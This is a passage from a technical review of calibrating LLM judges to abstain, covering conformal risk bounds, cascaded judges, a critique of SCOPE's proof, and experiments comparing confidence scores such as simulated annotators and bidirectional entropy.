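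Monotone risk improves coverage. Suppose a judge makes five errors on its 50 most confident calibration items, perhaps because a few have odd labels, and only 16 on the next 400. If the first threshold on the list accepts only those 50 items, it fails, and the judge skips everything. A threshold that accepted all 450 would have had 21 errors, an observed risk of less than 5%, and would have passed easily. The guarantee still holds when the judge skips every item, but it is useless.

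Angelopoulos and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting the procedure start at several points on the list and dividing δ among them. With two starting points, each run tests at level δ/2, and a run that began at the 450-item threshold would succeed. With 20 starting points and δ = 0.10, a threshold with no errors needs 51 accepted items to pass instead of 22, which is still fewer than the Bonferroni correction requires for 1,000 thresholds.

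A better-ordered score is therefore worth having, as Jin and colleagues argue, but they are wrong that the guarantee depends on it. In one of their comparisons, the target was missed in all 1,000 splits, which an unreliable score cannot explain by itself. If the theorem's conditions had held, most splits would have produced either a valid threshold or no threshold, even with a useless score. At least part of the cause must be something else, such as how the experiment tested its thresholds or sampled its items.

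### Dividing δ in a cascade

Jung and colleagues calibrate the judges in a cascade in the order that the judges see the items. They use the whole calibration set to choose the first judge's threshold, remove the items that this judge accepts, and use the remaining items to choose the second judge's threshold.

In a cascade of m judges, each judge's threshold may by chance fail to meet the target. Testing each judge at a level of δ/m keeps the total chance of failure to at most δ. With three judges and δ = 0.10, the level for each is about 0.033.

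The guarantee for the whole cascade takes two steps. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of accepted verdicts that come from each judge, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ the judges' risks on the items they accept. The overall risk is the weighted average

R_cascade = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the cascade misses the target only if at least one judge does. The probability that at least one of the three judges misses the target is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, or 3 × δ/3 = δ. This limit holds even though the judges tend to err on the same items.

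The division makes every test harder to pass. A judge that makes no errors needs at least 33 accepted items to pass at the 90% target, because 0.9³² is still slightly above 0.033. Later judges are also tested on fewer items. If the first judge accepts 300 of 500 calibration items, only 200 remain for testing the second.

The first judge's threshold determines which items the second judge is tested on, and the labels of those same items helped to set that threshold. This leaves a gap in the proof, which assumes that the threshold was fixed in advance. The effect is probably small. It may even make the procedure more cautious, because testing tends to stop where the first judge has just made several errors, and those items are likely to be hard for the second judge too. A user can close the gap by calibrating each judge on separate labelled items, but each sample will then be smaller.

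### SCOPE's budget

SCOPE replaces the exact bound with a running balance. Its uncertainty score comes from showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, but the calibration rule would work with any score. Every accepted verdict that matches the human label adds α to the balance, and every accepted error subtracts 1 − α. The balance must reach at least 1. With n accepted items and k errors, this means

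(n − k) × α − k × (1 − α) ≥ 1

which simplifies to αn − k ≥ 1, or

(k + 1) / n ≤ α

SCOPE adds one error to the observed count, divides by the number of accepted pairs, and compares the result with the limit. For the 60 accepted pairs with six errors, the adjusted risk is 7/60, or 11.7%. SCOPE would therefore accept those verdicts at a target of 88% agreement, whereas the exact bound supports a target of only 83%.

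SCOPE chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies the rule, so it doesn't stop at the first failure. Badshah and colleagues point out that a threshold can fail and a more lenient one can pass, because the newly accepted items may push the balance either way. In the invented run above, the balance is 6 at a threshold of 0.85, 5 at 0.80 and 9 at 0.75. SCOPE would go at least as far as 0.75 and accept 300 items instead of 180.

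The following table gives the smallest number of accepted calibration items that satisfies each rule at a 90% target, with δ = 0.10 for the exact bound.

| Errors among accepted items | SCOPE | Exact bound, one judge | Exact bound, each judge in a cascade of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 33 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 | 60 | 91 | 109 |

With five errors, SCOPE needs (5 + 1) / 0.10 = 60 items. The exact bound needs 91 items, because P(Bin(n, 0.10) ≤ 5) must be at most 0.10, and it is 0.103 for 90 items and 0.098 for 91. In the cascade, this probability must fall to 0.033 for each judge, which takes 109 items.

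Badshah and colleagues criticise exact bounds and fixed-sequence testing for giving up a large share of the verdicts. *LEC* (2025), the source of SCOPE's rule, makes a similar case against methods that guard against the worst plausible risk. The criticism is strongest when the calibration set is small. With 200 accepted items, SCOPE allows 19 errors (an observed risk of 9.5%) and the exact bound allows 14 (7.0%). With 1,000 accepted items, the limits are 99 errors (9.9%) and 87 errors (8.7%). The difference narrows with more labels, so a user who can obtain them gives up only modestly more verdicts by using the exact bound.

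### Most calibration sets or the average one

The two rules differ because they aim at different guarantees. Jung and colleagues want the target met for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. SCOPE's theorem concerns the ratio

(expected number of accepted errors) / (expected number of accepted verdicts) ≤ α

where the expectation runs over both the calibration set and the new item. Imagine 1,000 users who each draw a calibration set, choose a threshold and judge new items. If the theorem holds, about 10% at most of all their accepted verdicts taken together are wrong. Users whose thresholds accept many items count for more in this total.

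The average risk across users can meet a target even when the risk for many of them exceeds it. If the target is 10% and all users have the same coverage, a risk of 8% for half of them and 12% for the other half meets the target exactly on average, but half of the users are above it. The average is also 10% if nine users in ten have a risk of 5% and the tenth has a risk of 55%.

The guarantee for most calibration sets has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't limit the risk for the remaining sets. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, nine users in ten might have a risk of exactly 10% while every verdict was wrong for the tenth. The average risk would then be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1, or 19%. This is unlikely in practice, since a threshold that passes by luck usually has a true risk only slightly above the limit, but the example shows that neither guarantee implies the other.

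The choice depends on how often the user calibrates. A developer who labels one calibration set and then judges a million pairs relies on a single draw, so a guarantee about the average over many draws is of little use to them. An organisation that recalibrates every week on fresh labels and combines the verdicts may reasonably care about the average.

### The error in SCOPE's proof

The February 2026 version of SCOPE's proof gives each item a loss L. A skipped item has L = 0, an accepted right verdict has L = −α and an accepted error has L = 1 − α. If the expected loss of a new item is zero or less, the average guarantee follows. The proof then proceeds in three steps:

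1. The losses of the n calibration items add up to −1 or less, because the calibration rule requires it.
2. Calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, so the new item's expected loss equals the expected average loss over all n + 1 items.
3. A new item's loss is at most 1 − α, so the total over all n + 1 items is at most −α. The expected loss is therefore at most −α / (n + 1), which is below zero.

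The second step is wrong. SCOPE computes the threshold from the n calibration items alone, and picks it because their total loss is low. The new item had no influence on the choice, so its expected loss can be higher. The step would be valid if the threshold depended on all n + 1 items in the same way. Badshah and colleagues take this step from *LEC* and cite it for the justification.

An example shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items, its confidence score is random, and the limit is α = 0.10. The judge's risk is 20% at every threshold, so SCOPE can satisfy the guarantee only by skipping every item. But in about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of calibration sets, the judge is right on all ten of the items with the highest confidence. The balance then reaches 1, and SCOPE accepts new items. Whenever it accepts any, 20% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, so the ratio in the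 theorem is 20%, twice the limit.

The example satisfies the theorem's only condition, that the items be exchangeable. The exact bound handles the same judge correctly. If the strictest threshold accepts 22 calibration items, that threshold passes only when all 22 verdicts are right, which happens in 0.7% of calibration sets. In the rest, the judge declines to answer every item.

SCOPE's proof therefore doesn't cover non-monotone risk, or even all monotone risk, since the risk in the example is the same at every threshold and so counts as monotone. The individual items' losses matter because standard proofs of average risk control assume that they all move in the same direction as the threshold changes. In SCOPE, when the threshold becomes lenient enough to admit an item, that item's loss falls from 0 to −α if the verdict is right but rises from 0 to 1 − α if it is wrong.

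Two papers from 2026 examine how far average guarantees hold without that assumption. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* studies a case in which every setting on a grid except the last has a risk above the limit. The more settings the user tries, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will look safe by chance. The average risk stays under control only if the calibration set is large compared with the logarithm of the number of settings. Because a logarithm grows slowly, a fine grid needs more labels than a coarse one, but not vastly more.

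*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats selective classification as one of its main applications. For general losses between 0 and 1, it shows that choosing from a grid of settings keeps the average risk below α plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration items. SCOPE's experiments used 1,000 calibration items, so 1/√n is about 0.03 before constants and logarithms are included. This worst-case term is large relative to a limit of 0.10.

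With an informative score and many labels, SCOPE probably does much better than the worst case. The average risk in its experiments was 0.097 to 0.099 at a limit of 0.10. The rule can still serve as a practical approximation, but until a corrected proof exists, the exact bound with fixed-sequence testing is the better choice for a user who needs a guarantee.

### Searching pairs of thresholds

Some judges have two thresholds. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again with a separate threshold. The user has to choose both thresholds, and pairs of thresholds have no single natural order from strict to lenient.

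The method applies the exact bound to every pair and keeps the one with the highest coverage among those that pass. With 1,000 calibration items, there can be up to a million pairs. The paper's main guarantee, however, is for a pair fixed in advance. The paper correctly proves that the error count is binomial for any fixed pair, but this gives little support for a guarantee about a pair chosen by searching.

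Suppose 20 pairs have a true risk just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one pair would pass in 64% of calibration sets. The true figure is lower because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items and tend to pass or fail together. But the bound doesn't give that figure, and the stated 5% no longer applies.

According to an appendix to the paper, a valid guarantee must account for the search, and the appendix adds a version with a Bonferroni correction. For a million pairs and δ = 0.05, each test uses a significance level of 0.00000005. At a limit of α = 0.10, a pair with no errors then needs 160 accepted items to pass, compared with 29 for a single pair fixed in advance. The next table compares coverage before and after the correction for the judge Qwen3-8B on four sets of factual questions.

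| Highest tolerated risk | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 87% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 100% → 93% | 24% → 0% | 49% → 0% |
| 20% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 82% → 5% | 74% → 30% |

The paper's claim that the correction barely reduces coverage on TriviaQA and PopQA holds at a limit of 20%, but at 10% the correction removes almost all coverage on both. The paper argues more convincingly that the correction is far too severe, since the correction treats a million overlapping tests as if each were a separate chance of error. The coverage a valid method could reach lies between the two figures in each cell.

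The paper also defends the uncorrected search by citing its experiments, in which the error rate stayed at or below the limit. Those rates are averages over 100 splits. The average can be below the limit even when many splits exceed it, so it cannot confirm a guarantee that is supposed to hold for 95% of calibration sets. The guarantee success rate would be a more direct test.

There are better options than a full Bonferroni correction. When the settings have several dimensions, Angelopoulos and colleagues split the calibration data in two. They use the first part to choose a promising sequence of settings and the second part to test them in that order, stopping at the first failure. Because the second part did not influence the order, the usual proof applies and each test can use the full δ. However, splitting leaves less data for the tests.

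In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) develop a bound that remains valid after a search over a finite grid of threshold pairs, even when the loss isn't monotone. The user must fix the grid before looking at the data reserved for the final test. Their method also guarantees a minimum coverage. The methods of Jung and colleagues and of Badshah and colleagues don't, so a judge that skips every item satisfies both of their guarantees. Yu and Liu tested their method on images, not on AI judges. On one image dataset it certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound could, but on another the simpler bound did better.

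## Experiments that compare confidence signals

For a given judge and reliability target, coverage depends on how well the confidence score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. Researchers study this by changing the score while keeping the judge and the items the same. They have reached different conclusions about which score ranks verdicts best.

### How much a better score can recover

Rabanser and Papernot give five causes for the gap to perfect ordering. A new confidence score for the same judge can reduce only one of them, bad ordering, which they call ranking error.

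Suppose the earlier judge, which agreed with humans on 78 of 100 pairs, has a 96% chance of agreeing on each of 50 easy pairs and a 60% chance on each of 50 hard ones. With a confidence score that matched these odds exactly, the judge would answer the easy pairs first. At a 90% agreement target, it could then add ten hard pairs, because on average 48 + 6 = 54 of the 60 verdicts would be right. No score based only on these odds can do better than this 60% coverage, although a score that ranked every right verdict above every wrong one would allow about 87%.

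A worse score might put 40 easy pairs and 10 hard ones in the top 50. Its agreement at 50% coverage would be 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 60% = 88.8%. The gap to perfect ordering then splits into two parts:

100% − 88.8% = (100% − 96%) + (96% − 88.8%)

The first 4 points come from the labels and the judge, so no score can recover them. The other 7.2 points are ranking error.

This split is exact, but Rabanser and Papernot's inequality, which adds up their error terms, can fail as printed. Suppose humans prefer answer A with 30% probability on every pair, and the judge always picks A. At low coverage the gap is 0.7. The printed formulas give 0.3 for label noise and zero for every other term, because the term for model limits is zero whenever the judge picks the first label, even if that label is usually wrong. The list of causes is still useful, but the sum of the terms isn't a reliable bound.

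In tests on a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, excess AURC depended heavily on the items. The model answered multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, with its own probability as the confidence score. Excess AURC was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The 12B version of the model scored 0.082 on the full set. A low AUROC on a preference dataset may likewise reflect noisy labels, so a fair comparison of two confidence scores needs the same judge and the same items.

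### How the scores are computed

The simplest score is the *probability of the chosen label*. Badshah and colleagues convert the model's raw outputs for "A" and "B" into probabilities that sum to one. If the outputs are 2.0 and 0.5, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.82, so the judge picks A with that confidence.

*Stated confidence*, which most papers call verbalised confidence, is a number the judge writes when prompted for one, for instance on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 1 (certainty).

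*Simulated annotators* is the score that Jung and colleagues introduced. The judge sees the item several times, each time after labelled examples from a different human annotator, and predicts what that annotator would choose. If p_j is the probability of answer A in run j, then

p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N and c(x) = max(p̄, 1 − p̄)

If five runs assign A probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, the average is 0.71, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.71. The standard setting has five annotators with five examples each. The average also decides the verdict, so this method can change the judge's accuracy as well as its confidence.

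*Bidirectional preference entropy*, the score used in SCOPE, comes from showing the pair in both orders and averaging the probability of the same answer. A judge with a strong position bias might give answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so the judge has almost no real preference, though the first order alone would suggest near certainty. SCOPE converts the average into an entropy:

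s(x) = −[ p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄) ]

Here the entropy is 0.688, just below its maximum of 0.693 for an even split. With two answers, ranking items by entropy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by max(p̄, 1 − p̄), so any improvement in ordering comes from the second reading of the pair, not from the entropy formula.

The *learned ranker* of Jin and colleagues starts from the same kind of annotator examples as simulated annotators but runs the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five annotators give 155 prompts per item. A small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one score. It trains on pairs of items, one that the judge got right (i) and one that it got wrong (j), with the loss

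log( 1 + exp( −(c_i − c_j − γ) / 0.1 ) )

The loss is small only if the right verdict's score exceeds the wrong one's by clearly more than the margin γ. A wider margin protects better against overfitting but is harder to achieve. The procedure therefore adjusts γ during training and adds a penalty that grows with the network's weights and shrinks as the margin widens.

### Simulated annotators and the random-label test

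Jung and colleagues compared scores on AlpacaEval and TL;DR after removing ties. The next table gives their results for GPT-4-turbo. In the two middle rows for simulated annotators, they kept the method but replaced the annotators' own labels with random labels or with the majority label.

| Score | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen label | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
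| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Simulated annotators, individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated annotators had the lowest calibration error and the highest AUROC on both datasets. On AlpacaEval, examples with random labels produced 0.063 of the 0.081 gain in AUROC over the plain probability. Those examples contain no information about anyone's preferences, so most of the gain probably comes from averaging over several different prompts rather than from simulating annotators. On TL;DR, random labels produced only 0.003 of the 0.024 gain, and real labels accounted for the rest.

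Jung and colleagues conclude that simulating diverse preferences helps. There is fairly good evidence that real labels help, but little that diversity does, since individual labels beat majority labels by 0.005 on one dataset and not at all on the other. This is convenient for users, because majority labels are easier to obtain than several people's separate judgments.

Simulated annotators helped weaker judges more. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, the plain probability had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than a random ordering, and simulated annotators raised the AUROC to 0.632. Agreement with humans also rose, from 62% to 68%, so higher coverage would come partly from better verdicts.

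More computation did not reliably produce a better confidence score. Jung and colleagues also had Mistral-7B write 20 chains of reasoning per item and measured how much the chains varied. The best of these measures was semantic entropy, which groups the chains by meaning and is high when they spread over many groups. Its AUROC was 0.572 on AlpacaEval, well below that of simulated annotators, and 0.650 on TL;DR, where simulated annotators reached 0.654.

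### Reading each pair in both orders

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on 2,000 pairs each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. Bidirectional entropy had a higher AUROC than the plain probability in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.025 on average. The gains ranged from 0.047 to 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B but were all below 0.01 for Llama-3.1-70B. With 2,000 items and 75% agreement, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.012. The difference between the two scores can be estimated more precisely than that because both used the same items, but gains of 0.001 to 0.003 are still too small to rely on.

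The same experiments illustrate why calibration error is a poor guide for selective judging. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 in every combination, so it was useless for choosing which items to skip. Yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than that of bidirectional entropy in seven of the 12 combinations, despite the paper's claim that entropy was better calibrated in most of them.

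Badshah and colleagues then compared bidirectional entropy with simulated annotators on the two smaller judges. This is the AUROC for each:

| Judge and dataset | Plain probability | Simulated annotators | Bidirectional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 0.658 | 0.594 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 0.727 | 0.689 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 0.709 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
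| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.704 | 0.600 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 0.739 | 0.627 | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.697 | 0.608 | 0.744 |

Bidirectional entropy performed best in every comparison. Simulated annotators did worse than the plain probability every time, the opposite of what Jung and colleagues found.

Part of the explanation is probably that Badshah and colleagues computed the confidence of simulated annotators as the share of the five runs that voted for the winning answer, instead of averaging the probabilities. Five votes on two answers can give only three values: 60%, 80% or 100%. If 80% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones were unanimous, 48% of all right–wrong pairs would tie at 100%. AUROC counts each tie as half a correctly ordered pair. Users also couldn't set a threshold stricter than unanimity.

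They also drew the examples at random from a pool of 50 instead of taking them from individual annotators. That change probably matters less, because Jung and colleagues lost almost nothing when they used majority labels. A fair test would give both methods the full probabilities and might also run each simulated annotator in both answer orders.

### A score trained on human labels

Jin and colleagues compared the learned ranker with simulated annotators and simpler scores, using five judges and four datasets. The ranker had the highest AUROC in all 20 combinations of judge and dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B.

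| Score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen label | 0.599 | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.627 |
| One annotator's examples | 0.608 | 0.637 | 0.752 | 0.636 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.751 | 0.631 |
| Learned ranker, no margin or penalty | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.761 | 0.658 |
| Learned ranker | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.784 | 0.702 |

Across the 20 combinations, the full ranker beat simulated annotators by about 0.064 on average. Training the same network without the margin and penalty accounted for about 0.023 of that gain, so controlling overfitting mattered more than training itself. The penalty's strength needs to be chosen carefully. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, making it one hundred times stronger than recommended lowered AUROC from 0.667 to 0.609, which was worse than using no penalty.

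The comparison is uneven, however. For each dataset, the ranker trained on about 3,000 additional labelled examples, while simulated annotators needed 25. It also had 155 probabilities per item instead of five. Jin and colleagues did not test a simple model trained on the same labels with fewer prompts, which would show whether the extra calls are necessary.

Their results also weaken the case for using five simulated annotators. A single prompt with one randomly chosen annotator's examples was better in six of the 20 combinations, and its AUROC was only about 0.004 lower on average. Similarly, Jung and colleagues found that using separate annotators had a modest benefit.

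No experiment here compares the learned ranker directly with bidirectional entropy, but both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena, which allows a rough comparison. The plain probability had an AUROC of 0.732 in one study and 0.729 in the other. Bidirectional entropy raised it by 0.010 and the learned ranker by 0.046. The samples and prompts differed, so this is only weak evidence that the learned ranker is better.

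### Why the studies rank the scores differently

Results can differ even for the same judge on the same dataset. Jung et al. and Jin et al. both tested Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval and TL;DR, and both averaged probabilities from simulated annotators.

| Dataset | Study | Plain probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Jung and colleagues | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 |
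| AlpacaEval | Jin and colleagues | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.582 |
| TL;DR | Jung and colleagues | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.654 |
| TL;DR | Jin and colleagues | 0.581 | 0.580 | 0.599 |

On AlpacaEval, simulated annotators scored higher than the plain probability in both studies, but by 0.175 in the first and only 0.002 in the second. Differences in the sampled items, the prompts or the exact version of Mistral could all contribute to this gap, and the published results don't separate their effects.

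Which signal works better also depends on the dataset. Jin and colleagues found that simulated annotators did better than the plain probability in 17 of 20 combinations. All three exceptions were on Chatbot Arena, where each pair has one visitor's vote, so the method cannot draw on the habits of known annotators.

The ranking of confidence signals can also change with the measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The share of repeated answers that agreed correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence had the better AURC (0.30 against 0.44, where lower is better). Fifty questions are too few to establish either ranking, and answering questions is a different task from judging. Still, a user choosing a score should compare candidates on their own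 labelled items, at the coverage they expect to use.

### Judges that reason or hide their probabilities

The probability scores above come from judges that give a verdict immediately. Badshah and colleagues removed the usual request for an explanation from their prompt so they could read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. Many current judges reason first, and their providers often hide the probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided no token probabilities for its Claude models as of March 2026, and that OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models while reasoning was on.

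Access to a verdict's probability may not help on its own. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and a yes-or-no verdict in a structured format. The verdict had a probability above 0.999 in more than 99% of cases, probably because the analysis had already settled it. The probability's AUROC was 0.523 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 0.371 on SummEval, where the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its article.

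VERDI instead computes confidence from the text of the analysis. It measures the share of reasoning steps that support the verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. A logistic regression combines these with simple features such as length and the number of hedging words. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC was 0.717 on SummEval and 0.737 on FEVER. For GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model which does not expose its probabilities, it was 0.755 on SummEval and 0.662 on FEVER.

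The comparison with probabilities is somewhat unfair, because VERDI learned from labels and the probability baseline did not. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, the probability had an AUROC of 0.325 and VERDI had 0.637. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probability tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. A user who learned this from labelled data could accept the least probable verdicts first, which would give an AUROC of 0.675, higher than VERDI's. Reversing the order would add almost nothing on FEVER, where the same probability had an AUROC of 0.479.

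VERDI's more basic limit is that a judge can reason consistently toward a wrong verdict. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the reasoning steps supported the wrong verdict. The method also applies only to checking claims against evidence, and Qi and colleagues leave judging which of two answers is better as an open problem.

For open models, a user can read confidence from the network's internal activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations at the judge's last token, to predict whether the verdict was right. They compared it with the judge's stated confidence and with a majority vote over ten samples. The table gives the ECE of J1 Llama 70B, a model trained to reason before judging. The first dataset, PPE Correctness, contains pairs with one objectively correct answer. The probe's training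 data came from the same source but contained different items.

| Score | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.078 |
| Vote over ten samples | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.031 |
| Linear probe | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.140 |

The probe was best calibrated on the two harder datasets and worst on RewardBench, where its confidence scores were too low. Radharapu and colleagues also found that the probe's high-confidence verdicts were more accurate than those of other methods, but that there were fewer of them. Lowering all of a score's values would have the same effect at a fixed threshold, so this result doesn't show that the probe ranks verdicts better. Comparing the methods' accuracy at equal coverage would show whether it does.

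Stated confidence may be more useful in reasoning models than the results for older judges suggest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) refined it by taking a probability-weighted average of the ten possible digits after "0.", which avoids many of the ties between rounded numbers. On question answering, this score had an AUROC of 0.836, and fine-tuning the model for calibration raised it to 0.877 on the same kind of questions. These figures may not hold for pairwise judges, because preferences may be harder to predict than factual correctness. The method also requires the digit probabilities, which users of closed reasoning models may not have.

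### What each score costs

The scores differ in how many times the judge must run and in what the user must be able to see. The table uses the settings from the experiments above and leaves out the human labels for the calibration set, which every score needs.

| Score | Judge calls per item | Access needed | Additional human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen label | 1 | Token probabilities | None |
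| Stated confidence | 1 | Text only | None |
| Bidirectional entropy | 2 | Token probabilities | None |
| Simulated annotators | 5 | Token probabilities, or text only for a vote share | 25 |
| Vote over repeated samples | 10 | Text only | None |
| Semantic entropy of reasoning | 20 | Token probabilities and a second model to compare meanings | None |
| VERDI | 1 | Text of the analysis | Several hundred |
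| Linear probe | 1 | Internal activations | Thousands |
| Learned ranker | 155 | Token probabilities | About 3,000 per dataset |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of price. A call that produces one letter costs much less than one that produces a page of reasoning, and the examples in simulated annotators' prompts make those prompts longer. With GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues found that five simulated annotators cost five times as much as one but raised agreement only from 77.8% to 78.5% when the judge answered every question.

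For a pairwise judge with visible probabilities, bidirectional entropy is the most sensible starting point. It needs no additional labels, and many users already run both orders to check for position bias. The learned ranker is harder to justify at scale because judging a million pairs would take 155 million calls, compared with two million for bidirectional entropy. A user could often buy a stronger judge for that money. A stronger judge may also agree with humans on more items overall, while reranking the same verdicts cannot increase that agreement.

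## Repeated-split experiments with a cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues tested their method on summaries and chatbot answers with a cascade of three judges. The accepted verdicts reached the target in slightly more than 90% of random splits on each of three datasets, and the cascade covered between 43% and 63% of items. The experiments show in detail how agreement, coverage and cost trade off, although some of the published figures are inconsistent with the procedure that produced them.

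### Three judges and a thousand splits

The cascade starts with Mistral-7B, a small open model, then moves to GPT-3.5-turbo and finally GPT-4-turbo, all of which are now old. It skips an item only if all three judges fall below their thresholds.

Two pairs from Chatbot Arena show how the cascade divides the work. Mistral-7B settled a question about who Nikola Tesla was, where one answer was a four-word phrase and the other a full paragraph. A translation puzzle in an invented language went all the way to GPT-4. Human annotators were unanimous on both pairs, and both judges agreed with them. (The winning paragraph refers to Tesla as "she", so agreement with humans is no proof that an answer is accurate.)

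The researchers ran 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.10. Each split had 500 calibration items, except on Auto-J, a smaller dataset, where each had 392. They derived confidence from simulated annotators, using five on TL;DR and Chatbot Arena and three on Auto-J.

### Coverage and success rates

The researchers compared the cascade with three simpler approaches. One accepts every verdict from GPT-4. Another sets the confidence threshold equal to the target, so a 90% target means a threshold of 0.90. The last uses the lowest threshold that keeps the observed risk on the calibration set within the limit, with no statistical margin. Each cell gives coverage, then the guarantee success rate.

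| Method | TL;DR, target 90% | Chatbot Arena, target 85% | Auto-J, target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no skipping | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| GPT-4, face value | 89.6%, 42.0% | 95.2%, 0.1% | 72.0%, 2.4% |
| Cascade, face value | 64.6%, 0% | 79.7%, 0.3% | 84.4%, 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, no margin | 5.6%, 54.7% | 0%, 0% | 12.1%, 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no margin | 9.4%, 79.0% | 40.5%, 57.2% | 27.9%, 52.1% |
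| GPT-4, no margin | 57.7%, 47.5% | 60.9%, 54.4% | 42.9%, 56.5% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7%, 90.8% | 63.2%, 91.0% | 42.6%, 90.2% |

Taking confidence at face value nearly always failed, because the judges were overconfident. The one exception, a 42.0% success rate on TL;DR, is hard to believe. In the same paper's tests of confidence scores, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 76% to 79% of TL;DR pairs. At that rate, even a perfect ranking of the pairs by confidence could give at most 88% agreement at 89.6% coverage, so the judge should almost never have reached 90%.

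The cascade with the exact bound met the target far more often than GPT-4 without a margin and covered about as many items, so the margin appears to reduce coverage very little.

However, the methods compared seem to differ in more than the margin. Mistral-7B alone, with no margin, covered 5.6% of TL;DR pairs. In the cascade, where it had to pass a stricter test, it gave 28.3% of the accepted verdicts, or 15.8% of all pairs. This should not happen with the same confidence score, because any threshold that passes the exact bound also passes the rule without a margin. On Chatbot Arena the figures are 0% alone and 15.0% in the cascade. The simpler approaches probably used a weaker confidence score. Their success rates still show that leaving out the margin is risky, but a user can't work out from the table how much the margin reduces coverage.

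### Why the coverage figures do not rank the tasks

Coverage was 63.2% on Chatbot Arena and 55.7% on TL;DR, but the targets were different, so these figures don't show that chatbot answers are easier to judge than summaries. The researchers also ran the cascade at other targets, and which dataset had higher coverage depends on the target.

| Target | TL;DR | Chatbot Arena | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
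| 70% | 96.0% | 100% | 60.8% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 99.9% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 42.6% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% | not reported |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% | not reported |

Coverage is higher on Chatbot Arena than on TL;DR for targets up to 80%, but lower from 85%. At a 95% target, which the researchers tried only on TL;DR, coverage fell to 28.9%.

A common target doesn't make the tasks fully comparable either, because TL;DR's labels are majority votes, while the other two datasets have one person's label per pair. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. A judge that picks A matches one randomly chosen person 80% of the time and the majority of five randomly chosen people 94% of the time. The same verdicts would score higher against majority-vote labels like TL;DR's.

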